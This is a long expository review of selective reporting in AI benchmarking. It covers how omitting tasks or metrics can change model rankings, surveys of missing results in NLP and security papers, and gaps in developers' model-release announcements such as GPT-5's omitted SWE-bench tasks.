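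One might expect a longer list of tasks to help, but Oh found that the HELM MMLU results were about as fragile with 57 subjects as with 7. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that model A's lead over model B varies from task to task like a normal distribution. Removing the fifth of tasks on which A does best leaves those below the 80th percentile, $c = 0.84$, and their average is

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid Z<c] = -\frac{\varphi(c)}{\Phi(c)} = -\frac{0.28}{0.80} = -0.35 .$$

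A's average lead therefore falls by 0.35 standard deviations, and B overtakes if the lead was smaller than that. The size of the fall depends on the share of tasks hidden, not on the total number. Someone who shows only the fifth of tasks that most favour B can overturn a lead of up to 1.4 standard deviations. The average lead on HELM MMLU was 0.53, so hiding a fifth of the tasks could not reverse a lead of that size, but hiding four fifths could. Selection can therefore distort a comparison much more when a model is tested on five of 25 possible benchmarks than when it has a few gaps in a single suite.

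Authors can change how models rank even with an ordinary-looking selection of tasks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pools questions from 54 benchmarks, sorts them by subject, and tests 15 open-weight models. The order of 29.5% of model pairs reversed between the science questions and those on art and sports. The median model moved five places between its best and worst subject. A paper that reported only science results would look reasonable, and its readers would have little reason to suspect that the subject had affected the ranking.

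### Chosen subsets and unchosen ones

Running every task in a benchmark is expensive, so other researchers have looked for small subsets that rank systems in the same order as the full benchmark. Their results show what happens when someone leaves out most of a benchmark without trying to make a system look better.

In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) studied the rankings of 31 text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, on 57 tasks from the benchmark MTEB. They picked subsets of the tasks without looking at the models' scores and compared the ranking from each subset with the ranking from all 57. For random subsets of two to twenty tasks, the rank correlation averaged about 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. When they chose tasks with very different written descriptions, it rose to about 0.96. Their typical selection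 method needed five or six tasks to reach 0.90 on average, and twelve to reach it reliably. In recommender systems, the typical method needed fifteen datasets to reach 0.90 on average, and no method reached it reliably even with twenty.

Language benchmarks can tolerate so many missing results because their scores tend to be correlated. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) examined three large matrices of language-model scores, one covering 5,452 models on the 57 MMLU subjects, and found that a few underlying factors explain most of the variation. In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) also found small subsets of three language benchmarks that preserved model ranks. Both findings fit the earlier calculation, in which the gain from choosing the best tasks shrinks as the correlation between them rises.

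Rankings of 31 models can correlate highly even when the top places change, and claims to be state of the art depend on those places. Gusev and Zaytsev also used mean reciprocal rank, which depends on the top of the ranking. On this measure random subsets averaged only about 0.64 out of 1, and the subsets with the most varied descriptions scored about 0.44, even though they preserved the overall order better. Small differences between models are also hard to detect with only a few test questions. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested methods that pick very small sets of questions. None could consistently rank two models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and reliable comparisons of similar models often needed as many as 250 questions.

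Benchmark makers also leave things out when they build a test, usually with no particular system in mind. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) studied WN18RR, which tests how well models predict relations between word meanings in the dictionary WordNet. The benchmark contains 41,105 of the 112,199 meanings that Li thought it should cover. Restoring the missing meanings as possible answers reversed one of 15 comparisons between models, and that reversal disappeared under a different metric. Leaving out nearly two thirds of the meanings had much less effect here than omissions chosen to distort the comparisons could have had.

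Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people to vote between two answers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing 0.00348% of the votes, about one in 29,000, was enough to change the top model if the votes were chosen for that purpose. When a random 1% of votes was removed instead, the same model stayed on top in 77% of trials. The study removed individual votes rather than whole tasks.

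Random selection can also be risky when a benchmark is small or uneven. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), random subsets of tasks preserved the ranking fairly well on average, but in the worst case on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the correlation with the full ranking fell to −0.19, which means the order was slightly reversed. Authors can also abuse methods for choosing subsets by adjusting the settings until a favoured model wins. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its own method and advises benchmark curators to publish all the settings before evaluating any model.

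In all these experiments, the researchers made the selections themselves, so the results can't show how often authors select results this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of such selection in real scores. It estimated language models' ability separately from nine benchmarks classed as optimisation targets and from ten others. If developers tuned their models for the first group, or reported those scores selectively, the models should look more capable there. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. It also would not detect selective reporting that was equally common in both groups.

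## What surveys of papers find left out

To find out how often authors omit results, researchers have to read published papers and count what is absent. Their counts depend on what they think a paper ought to contain and how they record what it doesn't mention. These surveys can measure how common gaps are, but a gap alone cannot show why results were left out. Most also cover papers from 2010 to 2022, so their percentages describe past reporting practices.

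### One metric where there could be several

Machine translation has had the most thorough survey. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) searched the main ACL conferences from 2010 to 2020 for papers with "MT" or "translation" in the title, and annotated by hand the 769 that compared at least two systems. They recorded which automatic metrics each paper used, whether it included human evaluation, whether it tested for statistical significance, and whether it copied scores from earlier work.

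BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the surveyed translation papers, and 74.3% used it without a second metric or human judges. In 2019 and 2020, that share was 82.1%. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they said were better than BLEU, but 89% of these never appeared in an ACL translation paper other than the ones proposing them.

A second metric can change the result. In a 2020 competition to translate Japanese news into English, the system NiuTrans beat Tohoku-AIP-NTT by 26.6 to 25.5 on BLEU, a statistically significant difference. On chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words, the two systems were nearly tied (0.535 and 0.536), and human judges ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first.

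The 74.3% figure doesn't measure how many papers hid a bad second score, because there are other reasons to leave one out. Marie and colleagues assume that authors report only BLEU mainly to compare their scores with earlier work, or because differences in BLEU are familiar. Reviewers also ask for BLEU, and one reviewer quoted in the paper was suspicious of a submission that reported METEOR, another translation metric, without it. Because nearly everyone reports BLEU, an author can hardly leave it out after a bad result, which limits selective reporting in one respect.

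Authors still have some choice in how they compute BLEU. Marie and colleagues rescored the same Tohoku-AIP-NTT output after common processing steps, such as lowercasing the text or splitting it into words differently, and its BLEU score rose from 25.5 to as much as 27.8. That gain is twice NiuTrans's winning margin. A tool called SacreBLEU standardises the calculation, but it was still far from widely adopted in 2020. If an author tried several procedures and reported only the highest score, a survey that counts missing results would not detect it.

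The share of these papers that reported a significance test peaked at 65.0% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Most authors relied instead on the size of the difference between scores, which can mislead. When Marie and colleagues replaced a single sentence of the Tohoku-AIP-NTT output with one token repeated 10,000 times, BLEU fell by 6.8 points, yet their test found no significant difference between the two versions. They counted a paper as having no test unless it mentioned one, so that count would include any paper whose authors ran a test and left it out because the result was disappointing.

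In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their systems with scores copied from earlier papers, a practice that had been rare before 2015. Copying saves a team from re-running other people's systems, but any results missing from the earlier paper are then missing from the comparison too. If the earlier team reported scores for three language pairs, a later team that copies those scores can compare systems on only those three.

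Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2022), in *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance*, covered all of NLP but counted benchmark datasets instead of papers. They used a July 2020 copy of Papers with Code, a website that collected published results through software and crowdsourcing. They excluded general metrics such as accuracy and F1, which left 491 datasets with language-specific metrics. BLEU was used on 61.1% of them, and in 80.2% of cases it was used alone. ROUGE, a family of metrics designed for summaries, came second at 23.2%, and many entries did not specify which ROUGE metric was used.

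This is weaker evidence about what authors omit, because a result missing from the website may still appear in the paper. The full database held 32,209 results from 3,867 papers, or about eight per paper. *MetaLead* (2026) collected 3,568 results from 43 machine learning papers, or about 83 per paper, by recording every result in the text and tables but not the figures. Much of the difference must come from baselines and variants of the main system, which *MetaLead* includes. But it was created partly because earlier datasets of this kind kept only the best results. Someone who relies on such a repository could wrongly conclude that authors omitted results that the repository left out.

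### Missing details about how a score came about

In 2020, the main NLP conferences began asking authors to complete a reproducibility checklist with each submission. Authors had to say whether they had included the listed information, but they did not have to include it. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021, excluding papers that were withdrawn or rejected without review. Overall, 62.7% of answers were "yes", but the share was lower for some of the items most useful for judging a score.

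| Checklist item | Share answering "yes" |
|---|---|
| Explanation of the metrics | 81.2% |
| Exact number of training and evaluation runs (two conferences) | 58.9% |
| Validation result for each test result | 51.4% |
| Link to code | 45.9% |
| Number of trials in the search for settings (three conferences) | 39.2% |
| Summary statistics, such as variance or error bars | 37.1% |

Readers need to know the number of trials to allow for the winner's curse, and most of these submissions did not report it. Some trained no models and so answered "not applicable". No checklist item asked whether the researchers had tested their system on anything they left out of the paper.

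If authors release their code, an outsider can at least run a missing test. Submissions without code often lacked other information as well. Magnusson and colleagues looked at whether submissions reported hardware, running time and model size, which help a reader estimate how much computing the work required. Among submissions without code whose authors answered yes or no for all three items, 29.8% reported all of them and 21.2% reported none. For 19.6% of submissions without code, authors said they did not explain their metrics. Without an explanation, a score can be impossible to interpret if the metric has several versions.

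Some of this has ordinary explanations. Companies may not be free to release code, some authors planned to release it after acceptance, and some answered "no" when they meant the item did not apply. Overreporting may be a larger source of error, because authors were describing their own papers. At NeurIPS in 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7%.

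Submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, except when every answer was "yes". Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors in this group ticked every box without checking. In *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*, Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022) argue that rigour often doesn't improve a paper's chances, because every extra detail gives reviewers something to criticise. The general pattern seems to conflict with this, but careful teams may write better papers, so the pattern doesn't show that reviewers reward disclosure.

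Two of the exceptions among individual items fit Ulmer and colleagues' argument better. Submissions that reported validation results or summary statistics, the items most likely to reveal a lucky test score, had below-average acceptance rates. If reviewers do penalise authors for showing how much their results vary, authors have a reason to leave that information out. But Magnusson and colleagues suggest only that the community had not fully accepted these practices as norms, and the papers that included the information may have differed in other ways.

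More recent checklists still have large gaps. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 that criticise or discuss evaluation, and sorted the papers' complaints into 22 recurring concerns. The current ACL checklist addresses eight of the 22 and the NeurIPS checklist six. Both include items on transparency and reproducibility, but neither has an item on leaderboard practices. Selective reporting is not a separate concern among the 22.

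Dhar and colleagues counted papers that discuss problems, so their figures don't show how often authors leave things out. In their sample, 46.9% of the ACL papers discuss problems with metrics and only 8.9% discuss problems with reporting, compared with 10.8% of papers from other machine learning venues. The share discussing reproducibility rose from 1.7% of papers up to 2021 to 15.0% of those from 2022 to 2024. Reporting may have become worse, or critics may have become more interested in it. Interest can also fade while a problem remains. None of the papers from 2022 to 2024 received either of the two labels for statistical testing, although Marie and colleagues had found authors abandoning significance tests only a few years earlier.

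### Dropped parts of a standard suite

The surveys described above cover metrics and documentation. The closest equivalent for missing components comes from computer security. Software that defends a program against attack usually slows it down, and researchers measure this slowdown, or overhead, with suites of test programs. In *Benchmarking Crimes*, van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018) examined all 50 papers on such defences that met their criteria at the four leading security conferences in 2010 and 2015. Two people independently checked each paper for 22 faults. They disagreed on eight papers and settled those by discussion.

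The readers counted a selection of test programs as a fault only when it lacked a proper justification. They found this fault in 28 of the 42 papers to which the question applied (67%). All 18 papers using the popular suite SPEC CPU left out its Fortran programs, which the readers accepted because the defences were prototypes that handled only C or C++. They also accepted omissions where the underlying software could not run a program, if this was clear from the paper.

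The two-thirds figure covers more than dropped components. In twelve cases, papers used part of a standard suite without explanation: four left out SPEC programs seemingly at random, four left out SPEC's whole floating-point section, and four used part of some other suite. The rest include mixing programs from two editions of SPEC, choosing one's own test programs without a clear reason, and testing a defence on an unsystematic selection of known vulnerabilities. The survey therefore does not show that two thirds of security papers drop parts of a standard suite.

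Van der Kouwe and colleagues did, however, think it very likely that the published averages understated the real slowdown, given which programs authors tended to omit. Overhead often differed at least tenfold between the best and worst programs in SPEC, and three programs (perlbench, xalancbmk and povray) often stood out for their high overhead. Some papers gave a wrong reason for an omission, such as claiming that a program did not perform the operations affected by the defence.

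Even so, they "found no evidence of deliberate cheating" and admit that some of their own earlier papers had similar flaws. This bias can arise without cheating, because the programs that a defence slows down most may also be the most likely to crash under it. Many authors didn't explain why they left programs out, so readers can't tell whether a program crashed or was omitted by choice.

NLP researchers can reuse the rule of counting only unexplained gaps, but the percentage doesn't carry over to NLP. The rule distinguishes papers that give a reason for leaving out a task, such as lacking a licence, from those that give none. It still requires trusting the explanations, and van der Kouwe and colleagues could catch mistaken ones only because they knew the test programs well.

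### WNLI, the task that systems failed

One of the best-known omissions in NLP was fully disclosed. Devlin and colleagues introduced the language model BERT in *BERT* (2018) and reported its results on eight of the nine GLUE tasks. They left out WNLI, which they called "problematic", because trained systems had scored below the majority-class baseline, the accuracy from always giving the most common answer. WNLI has little training data and, as *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) explains, comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning.

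The results are missing because the scores were low, which makes this a clear case of outcome-dependent missingness. Omitting them also raises the average. If a system scores 18 points lower on one task than its average on the other eight, dropping that task raises its mean by two points. BERT-large averaged 82.1 in the paper's table, while its official GLUE score was 80.5.

BERT's lead over its main rival, OpenAI's GPT, was smaller without WNLI, however. GPT scored 75.1 in the same table and 72.8 on the official leaderboard, so BERT led by 7.0 points without WNLI and 7.7 points on the official score. The two scores also differ in other ways, because the table's average counts MNLI's two test sets separately and uses a single metric for some tasks where the official score averages two. But there is no sign that Devlin and colleagues needed the omission to win. They explained it under the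 table, referred readers to a note by GLUE's organisers, and gave the official score in the text.

Other papers then made the same omission. *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (2019) leaves out WNLI and some of the GLUE metrics, and notes that its average is not comparable with the leaderboard's. *Out of Order* (2020) excludes WNLI because models did not do much better than chance. *Mask More and Mask Later* (2022) repeats the argument about the majority class and follows BERT's example, while *Pre-training Universal Language Representation* (2021) simply calls the task problematic and cites BERT.

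If every paper drops the same task by convention, none gains an advantage over the others by doing so. But authors who rely on precedent have less reason to check whether the original problem still exists. If a later system could solve WNLI, papers that followed the convention would hide that success too. Anyone who pools these papers will also have no evidence about WNLI, the one task excluded because systems did badly on it.

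### BEIR and its many subsets

Omissions are harder to handle when each paper leaves out different results. Thakur and colleagues designed *BEIR* (2021) to test whether search systems work on kinds of text and questions they were not trained for, so it deliberately covers a broad range, with 18 datasets across nine tasks. Two years later, Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues complained in *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) that many researchers were reporting "arbitrary subsets" of between 11 and 15 datasets. They knew the benchmark well, but they do not say how many papers they checked or give a rule for counting.

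Kamalloo and colleagues blame selective reporting on poor infrastructure. The first leaderboard was a spreadsheet that only the organisers could edit, and it fell out of date as more teams sent in results. Researchers instead published tables in their own papers, each with its own selection of datasets. Kamalloo and colleagues replaced the spreadsheet with a leaderboard that scores submissions automatically, but users can still keep their results private.

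Licences also lead papers to leave out datasets. *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search* (2023) uses ten of the 18 datasets, describes choosing a subset as "standard practice" because some are not public, and follows the selection in earlier work. *It's All Relative!* (2023) leaves out the tweet and news datasets because they are proprietary and were missing from the software library it used. It also leaves out duplicate-question retrieval, which did not suit its method of generating questions from documents. The same passage gives no reason for leaving out a fourth category, citation prediction.

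Kamalloo and colleagues published complete scores for five systems, which show how such omissions can change an average. BM25 is an older method that matches words, and the other four use neural networks. The metric, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The second column of averages below leaves out the three tweet and news datasets. The third leaves out only Touché-2020, a collection of arguments on controversial questions.

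| System | All 18 datasets | Without tweets and news | Without Touché-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLADE | 0.474 | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| Contriever | 0.448 | 0.459 | 0.462 |
| BM25 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.433 |
| uniCOIL | 0.428 | 0.443 | 0.436 |
| TAS-B | 0.424 | 0.433 | 0.436 |

On the full benchmark, BM25 beats two of the four neural systems. Without the tweets and news, it loses to uniCOIL, and a team might leave these out only because it lacks a licence. Without Touché-2020, BM25 falls to last place. The top two systems keep their positions in both cases, so these omissions affect only close comparisons. But researchers often wanted to claim that their neural system beat BM25, and for two of these systems, whether that is true depends on which datasets are missing.

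Teams have good reasons to distrust Touché-2020. It has only 49 queries, and Kamalloo and colleagues believe its relevance judgements favour systems that match words, because most systems in the original competition worked that way. All four neural systems score below BM25 on it. A team could therefore leave it out because the dataset is unfair, because the team's score is poor, or both. A survey that accepted technical justifications, as the security survey did, would class the omission as justified, even though it makes the neural systems look better than they do on the full benchmark.

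### HELM and the blank cells of 2022

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University found the largest gaps when they tried to compare language models across many benchmarks in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). They chose 16 core scenarios, each combining a task, a type of text and a language, and looked for existing results for 30 prominent models. On average, a model had results for only 17.9% of the scenarios, or about three of the 16. The original papers on Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic had no datasets in common. For several other models, the researchers knew of no public results.

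A cell counted as filled if the model's developers, or anyone who tested the model later, had reported a result under any conditions. Results in the same column might therefore not be comparable. On HellaSwag, a popular test of common sense, some results came from models with extra training for the task and others from models that had only received a prompt.

The 17.9% shows how little readers could compare in 2022, but it doesn't measure how much developers had withheld, because Liang and colleagues chose the 16 scenarios themselves, after most of the models had come out. Several scenarios had no earlier results for any model. They state that they are not accusing any individual team of evaluating improperly, and point out that prompting with a few examples, the method they used throughout, was not yet popular when T5's developers wrote their paper. The figure is also hard to compare with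 the 7.6% that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found in 2026, because their matrix had 316 benchmarks, and a lower percentage on a much longer list doesn't mean that reporting had become worse.

Cost was an obstacle, but a large organisation could afford the tests. Testing the 30 models on these and 26 further scenarios took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours. Liang and colleagues raised the average coverage of the core scenarios from 17.9% to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models account for the rest. Nearly all the missing tests could therefore have been run on the models they could access.

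## What developers leave out when they release a language model

Liang and colleagues could fill most of their table because they ran the tests themselves. Most people who follow language models rely on the scores developers choose to publish, which now often appear first in a blog post or press release. No reviewer checks these announcements, and they do not have to follow any benchmark's full protocol. The developer decides which benchmarks to report, how many of a benchmark's tasks to run, which prompts and tools to use, and whose scores to show beside its own.

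### Few benchmarks in common

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark named in the announcements of 139 generative models released in 2025. The models came from 11 developers, four of them Chinese and the rest American or European. For 27 of the releases, the announcement named no benchmark. The other 112 named a total of 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release.

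Even the most popular benchmark, a set of problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, appeared in only 46.8% of the releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. As a result, two models from different companies often have published scores on only a few of the same benchmarks.

Much of this fragmentation could arise without anyone hiding a result. The study's definition of a generative model includes those that produce images, audio or video, which need different tests. More than a quarter of the benchmarks (28.1%) came out during 2025, so developers who released models earlier that year could not have used them. Developers also like to use their own tests. They wholly or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks and used them on their own models, and rivals may be reluctant to adopt such tests.

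Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in model release announcements work mainly as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. Developers label the same benchmark differently, which supports this conclusion. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as a coding test. Others put it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Someone who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores may therefore be comparing different skills. But Baack and colleagues had no access to the scores that developers withheld, so they can't tell whether those were worse than the published ones.

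They also covered a single year and excluded model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. A score missing from their data may be in a model card published the same day.

A later count of coding benchmarks suggests that including model cards would not remove the fragmentation. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which introduces a test of software design, also surveys 39 releases by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026. The survey covered announcements, model cards and system cards, and found 26 public coding benchmarks. The table shows the five most common and one that a single developer used repeatedly.

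| Benchmark | Releases, of 39 | Developers, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 34 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20 | 6 |
| DeepSWE | 18 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 14 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 8 | 1 |

Of the 26 benchmarks, 14 (54%) were each reported by only one developer, and eight appeared in only one release. The average release had scores on 4.4 of the 26, so 17% of the cells in the matrix of releases and benchmarks are filled. All of these were general-purpose models whose developers compete on coding, so differences in purpose explain less of the missing data here than in the 2025 data. The near-universal use of Terminal-Bench shows that developers can settle on a common test. But the survey merged different versions of each benchmark, and scores from different versions may not be comparable.

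WildScores, Lin and Lin's collection of developer-reported scores, has 5,371 scores for 354 model configurations (a configuration is a model at a particular setting) on 148 benchmarks across many subjects. The scores cover 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark, or about 15 benchmarks per configuration. Lin and Lin left out benchmarks and models with too few scores, so the percentage would probably be lower if they had included everything developers had published. Some of the scores are also hard to compare. In one check, Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks because developers had tested their models under conflicting protocols.

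These incomplete scores are still informative. Lin and Lin tried to predict how models ranked on benchmarks they had set aside. When they used all the remaining benchmarks instead of a selected ten, the average rank correlation rose from 0.765 to 0.802 in the larger of their two tests. But the benchmarks they set aside also contained only published scores, so the test can't show whether unpublished scores would have changed the ranking.

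Outsiders seldom supply the results that developers leave out or check the ones they publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with a score, only one party had reported it. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

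### GPT-5 and the 23 missing tasks

Developers can also leave out part of a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and has to write a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gave GPT-5's score as 74.9% and called the model state of the art on key coding benchmarks. A footnote added that the score left out 23 of the 500 tasks, whose solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure".

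The missing tasks can move the score only so far. Let $p$ be the score on the tasks that OpenAI ran, $n$ the number of tasks in the benchmark and $m$ the number left out. The score on the whole benchmark must lie between

$$\frac{p\,(n-m)}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p\,(n-m)+m}{n} ,$$

where the lower limit counts every missing task as a failure and the upper limit counts every one as a success. With $p = 0.749$, GPT-5 solved about 357.3 of the 477 tasks. (No whole number of tasks out of 477 gives 74.9%, so the score is presumably an average over several runs.) The same footnote applies to OpenAI's earlier model o3.

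| How the 23 tasks count | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 74.9% | 69.1% |
| All failures | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| All successes | 76.1% | 70.5% |

GPT-5's lowest possible score is higher than o3's highest, so its lead over o3 doesn't depend on the missing tasks. GPT-5's score is much closer to the 74.5% that Anthropic announced for Claude Opus 4.1 two days before GPT-5 came out. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark, Anthropic had left out 11 tasks for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but used all 500 in later releases.

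GPT-5's published score is 0.4 points higher than Claude Opus 4.1's, but it leaves out 23 of the 500 tasks. On all 500, GPT-5 could be anywhere from 3.0 points behind to 1.6 ahead. It would need to solve about 15 of the 23 missing tasks, or 66%, to tie. It solved a higher percentage of the other 477, so it would stay ahead if the missing tasks were about as hard as the rest and fall behind if they were somewhat harder.

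Counting every omitted task as a failure is almost certainly too harsh. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for similar technical reasons, and at least one model had solved 11 of these on another leaderboard. Leaving out the 16 on that leaderboard would lower the score of GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, only from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI's stated reason concerns its computers, not GPT-5's answers. It left out the same tasks for every model in its table and published the task names, so an outsider could run them. None of this suggests that OpenAI dropped tasks because GPT-5 had failed them.

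The omission matters because the lead was so small, but other factors could also have reversed it. With 477 tasks and a score near 75%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 2 points. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking its solutions, and says this prompt did not help o3. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI improved its own tools, test environments and token limits in February 2026.

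Developers often compare their models with rivals without testing them all under the same set-up. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) used language models to code a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, and a script to check that each quotation was real. Developers had re-run the rival models under a single set-up in only 8 of the 40 reports.

The GPT-5 announcement also shows how a developer can emphasise a favourable part of a benchmark without omitting the rest. τ²-bench tests whether a model can use software tools to help customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The announcement's text presents GPT-5's telecom score of 96.7% as a new record, but the airline and retail scores appear only in a table near the end.

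| τ²-bench component | GPT-5 | o3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 62.6% | 64.8% | −2.2 |
| Retail | 81.1% | 80.2% | +0.9 |
| Telecom | 96.7% | 58.2% | +38.5 |
| Mean | 80.1% | 67.7% | +12.4 |

GPT-5 is clearly better than o3 on average, but the whole improvement comes from the telecom component. On the other two components together, it is slightly worse. Telecom was two months old and its makers had presented it as especially hard, so OpenAI had a reason to feature it. Still, someone who collects one number per benchmark from the text would record the telecom score of 96.7%, which is 16.6 points above GPT-5's average.

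### Do developers simply retire bad benchmarks?

The main innocent explanation for gaps in recent releases is that developers stop using benchmarks that are too easy or have faulty questions. If they drop a benchmark because it is too easy, scores should disappear first for the strongest models, since results near the ceiling no longer impress anyone, whereas if they are hiding poor results, the missing scores should belong to weaker models.

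MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, fits the first pattern. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found no published MMLU score, as of August 2026, for any of four leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. It also found no scores for them on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model that was well behind on harder tests, had reported scores of 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. The leading developers were unlikely to be hiding weakness on tests where a weaker model did so well.

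The change was under way in 2025. In the announcements that Baack and colleagues collected, MMLU was the most popular benchmark for fully open-source models but ranked only 35th for closed ones. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), nevertheless gives MMLU as an example of the benchmarks that almost all leading developers report. MMLU may stand for capability tests in general here, or the report may describe practice before the leading developers dropped it.

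SWE-bench Verified is a harder case because its best scores were not yet near 100% when OpenAI stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many tests were faulty. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that a correct fix need not have, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

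OpenAI's other reason was contamination. When given hints, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions, which they must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

These reasons look sound, and later scores support them. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. If those tasks were truly impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the record in February 2026 was already 80.9%. *SLR-Eval* cites a score of 97% from September 2026, which leaves at most 15 failures. Unless someone had repaired the tests, the best model must have passed at least 67 of the faulty tasks. Either the engineers overestimated how hard those tasks were to pass, or the model had prior information about what the tests checked.

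The audit still has the weakness described earlier, that poor results prompt a search for faults. OpenAI examined tasks that its own model had failed, but it didn't publish a similar review of the tasks that o3 solved, where it might have found tests that accept wrong answers. The 59.4% therefore applies only to the difficult tasks and doesn't measure how many passes were undeserved. However, OpenAI publicly announced that it had stopped reporting the benchmark altogether, and it recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. That leaves less room for selective reporting than deciding for each new model whether to report the benchmark.

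Developers don't always abandon a benchmark when someone finds errors in it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Baack and colleagues found that over 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 came after that report. They conclude that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. But chemistry, biology and medicine account for only about 18% of the questions, so the disputed answers might affect one question in twenty. That is a much smaller share than in SWE-bench Verified, and developers could reasonably have judged the rest of the test usable.

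Developers also leave out newer tests on which models still do poorly, and the tests' age or known errors can't easily explain why. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) examined the main results tables for four models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The tables had no scores for any of seven benchmarks that test how well a model uses information at different places in a long text. For seven benchmarks of coding and agents, they had 20 of 28 possible scores.

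At least two of these developers knew of the long-text tests. DeepSeek reported a score of 51.5 on one of them, LongBench-V2, but only for its base model, before the further training that turns it into a finished product. That score suggests the test was far from too easy. The developer of GLM-5.1 reported results on three other long-text tests for a small experimental model. Selective reporting would produce this sort of gap, but four models are a small sample, and the researchers were looking for a blind spot when they chose the benchmarks. OpenAI, by contrast, included a table of long-text results in its GPT-5 announcement, although it had created at least two of the tests itself.

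Strong models can also have missing scores. In the survey by Agarwal and Jain, Claude Opus 5 had the best score on SWE-bench Pro, 79.2%, but they found no scores for it on Terminal-Bench 2.1 or DeepSWE. They warn that such gaps can make a capable model seem absent from a field in which it is competitive. All six developers in the *SLR-Eval* survey, including Anthropic, had reported both benchmarks for at least one model, so Anthropic had no general policy of avoiding them.

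Counting published scores also fails to detect some selective reporting. For example, a developer can test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best version's result, which leaves no empty cell in a results table.

### Safety, social impact and other languages

Developers report capability scores much more fully than results on safety and social impact. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish capability scores but report few results on "responsible AI" benchmarks, which cover matters such as fairness, security and truthfulness. In the report's table of these benchmarks, which AI News describes as mostly empty, only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two. None of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in announcements dealt with bias, potential harms or safety, but their study excluded model cards, where developers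 usually put such results.

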